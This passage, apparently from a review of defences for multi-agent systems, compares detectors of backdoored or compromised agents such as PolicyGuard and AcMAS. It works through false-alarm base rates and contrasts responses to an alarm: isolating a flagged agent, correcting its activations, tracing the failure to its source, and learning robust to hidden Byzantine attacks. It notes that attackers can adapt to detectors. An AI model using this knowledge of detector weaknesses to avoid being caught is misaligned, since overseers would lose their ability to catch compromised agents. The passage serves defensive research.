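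PolicyGuard's average AUC over seven games was about 0.86 for both kinds of trigger. Its false-alarm rate is per step, so a normal agent would set off about 20 alarms in a 200-step episode. An attacker may also adapt to any of these detectors, which could lower detection rates.

### The cost of false alarms

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms when attackers are rare. Suppose 1% of agents are hostile, and the detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Among 10,000 agents, it flags 95 of the 100 hostile ones and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of the 590 flagged agents, or about 16%, are hostile.

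Let $H$ be the harm that a cautious policy avoids when the agent really is hostile, and $C$ the cost of needless caution when it is not. Switching after an alarm pays only if

$$95H > 495C, \qquad \text{or} \qquad H > 5.2\,C.$$

If 10% of agents were hostile, as in the traffic test in the table, a flagged agent would be hostile 68% of the time, and switching would be worthwhile once $H$ exceeded about $0.47C$. Tests with many attackers can therefore make a detector look more useful than it would be in ordinary use. If 1% of agents were hostile, an agent flagged at the AcMAS rates in the table would be hostile 19% of the time. If 1% of steps were compromised, a step flagged at PolicyGuard's Pong rates would be compromised 7% of the time, and switching would be worthwhile only if $H$ were more than 13 times $C$.

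Waiting for a second alarm helps if the detector's errors are independent. In the first example, a second alarm would raise the probability of hostility from 0.16 to 0.78, but requiring one would delay the response and increase the share of attackers missed from 5% to almost 10%. Errors about the same agent are often not independent, because a harmless agent that looks odd once is likely to look odd again.

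The right threshold also depends on the response. Having a person check a log takes little effort, so it can be worthwhile even when most alarms are false. An aggressive response, such as disabling the flagged agent, needs much stronger evidence because $C$ then includes the loss of a useful teammate.

### What happens after the alarm

Very few experiments test detection and response together. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva leave the response to future work, and Guo and Huang report how well PolicyGuard detects triggered steps but not what an agent should do after detecting one. The supervisor in the CAGE 4 experiments responded to intrusions, but it could see the true state of the network, so it did not need to detect them. BATPAL, the Bayesian method for teams with an unknown attacker, is an exception because its agents act on an estimate of who is hostile.

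Murimi tried cutting flagged traffic lights out of the communication network. This failed to meet the success criteria set in advance, and in one condition with noisy sensors it did significant harm.

Xu and colleagues had better results with a milder response. Instead of isolating a flagged agent, AcMAS moves its activation towards the normal reference and has it write its answer again:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \lambda\,(\mu - h).$$

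The correction strength $\lambda$ rises from 0 at a suspicion score of 0.12 to 1 at 0.35. In a question-answering task with five specialised agents, the team produced an answer in 98% of tasks with this correction and 68% when AcMAS isolated the agents it had flagged. Correction also reportedly restored nearly all of the team's accuracy. Attacks succeeded 5% of the time with correction and 15% with isolation. Both versions used the same detector, so the differences came from the response.

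A graded response also makes false alarms less harmful. It applies almost no correction to an agent just above the threshold, whereas isolation would remove that agent completely. This lowers $C$ in the false-alarm calculation for borderline cases, where mistakes are most likely.

A response can also target the wrong agent. In *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) attacked one member of a five-agent team during steps 5 to 8 of an episode. At step 7, their detector flagged a different agent, which had reacted strongly to the attacked agent's odd behaviour. Isolating the flagged agent would have removed a healthy team member and left the compromised one in place.

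To correct such mistakes, Shefin and colleagues trace the disturbance back through the team's learned value estimates, which indicate how much one agent's action affects another's expected return. Across their tests, this raised the share of episodes in which they correctly identified the source from 84.0–99.1% to 88.2–99.4%. The method assumes that each failure starts with a single agent, and the study did not test a response to the failure.

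A team can also try to protect itself without identifying the compromised agents. The learner in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) does this by looking for a joint policy with a good worst-case return. This avoids false accusations, but the paper proves that if attacks are unrestricted, no algorithm can use publicly visible feedback alone to certify that a policy is secure, because the attacks so far may not have been the worst possible.
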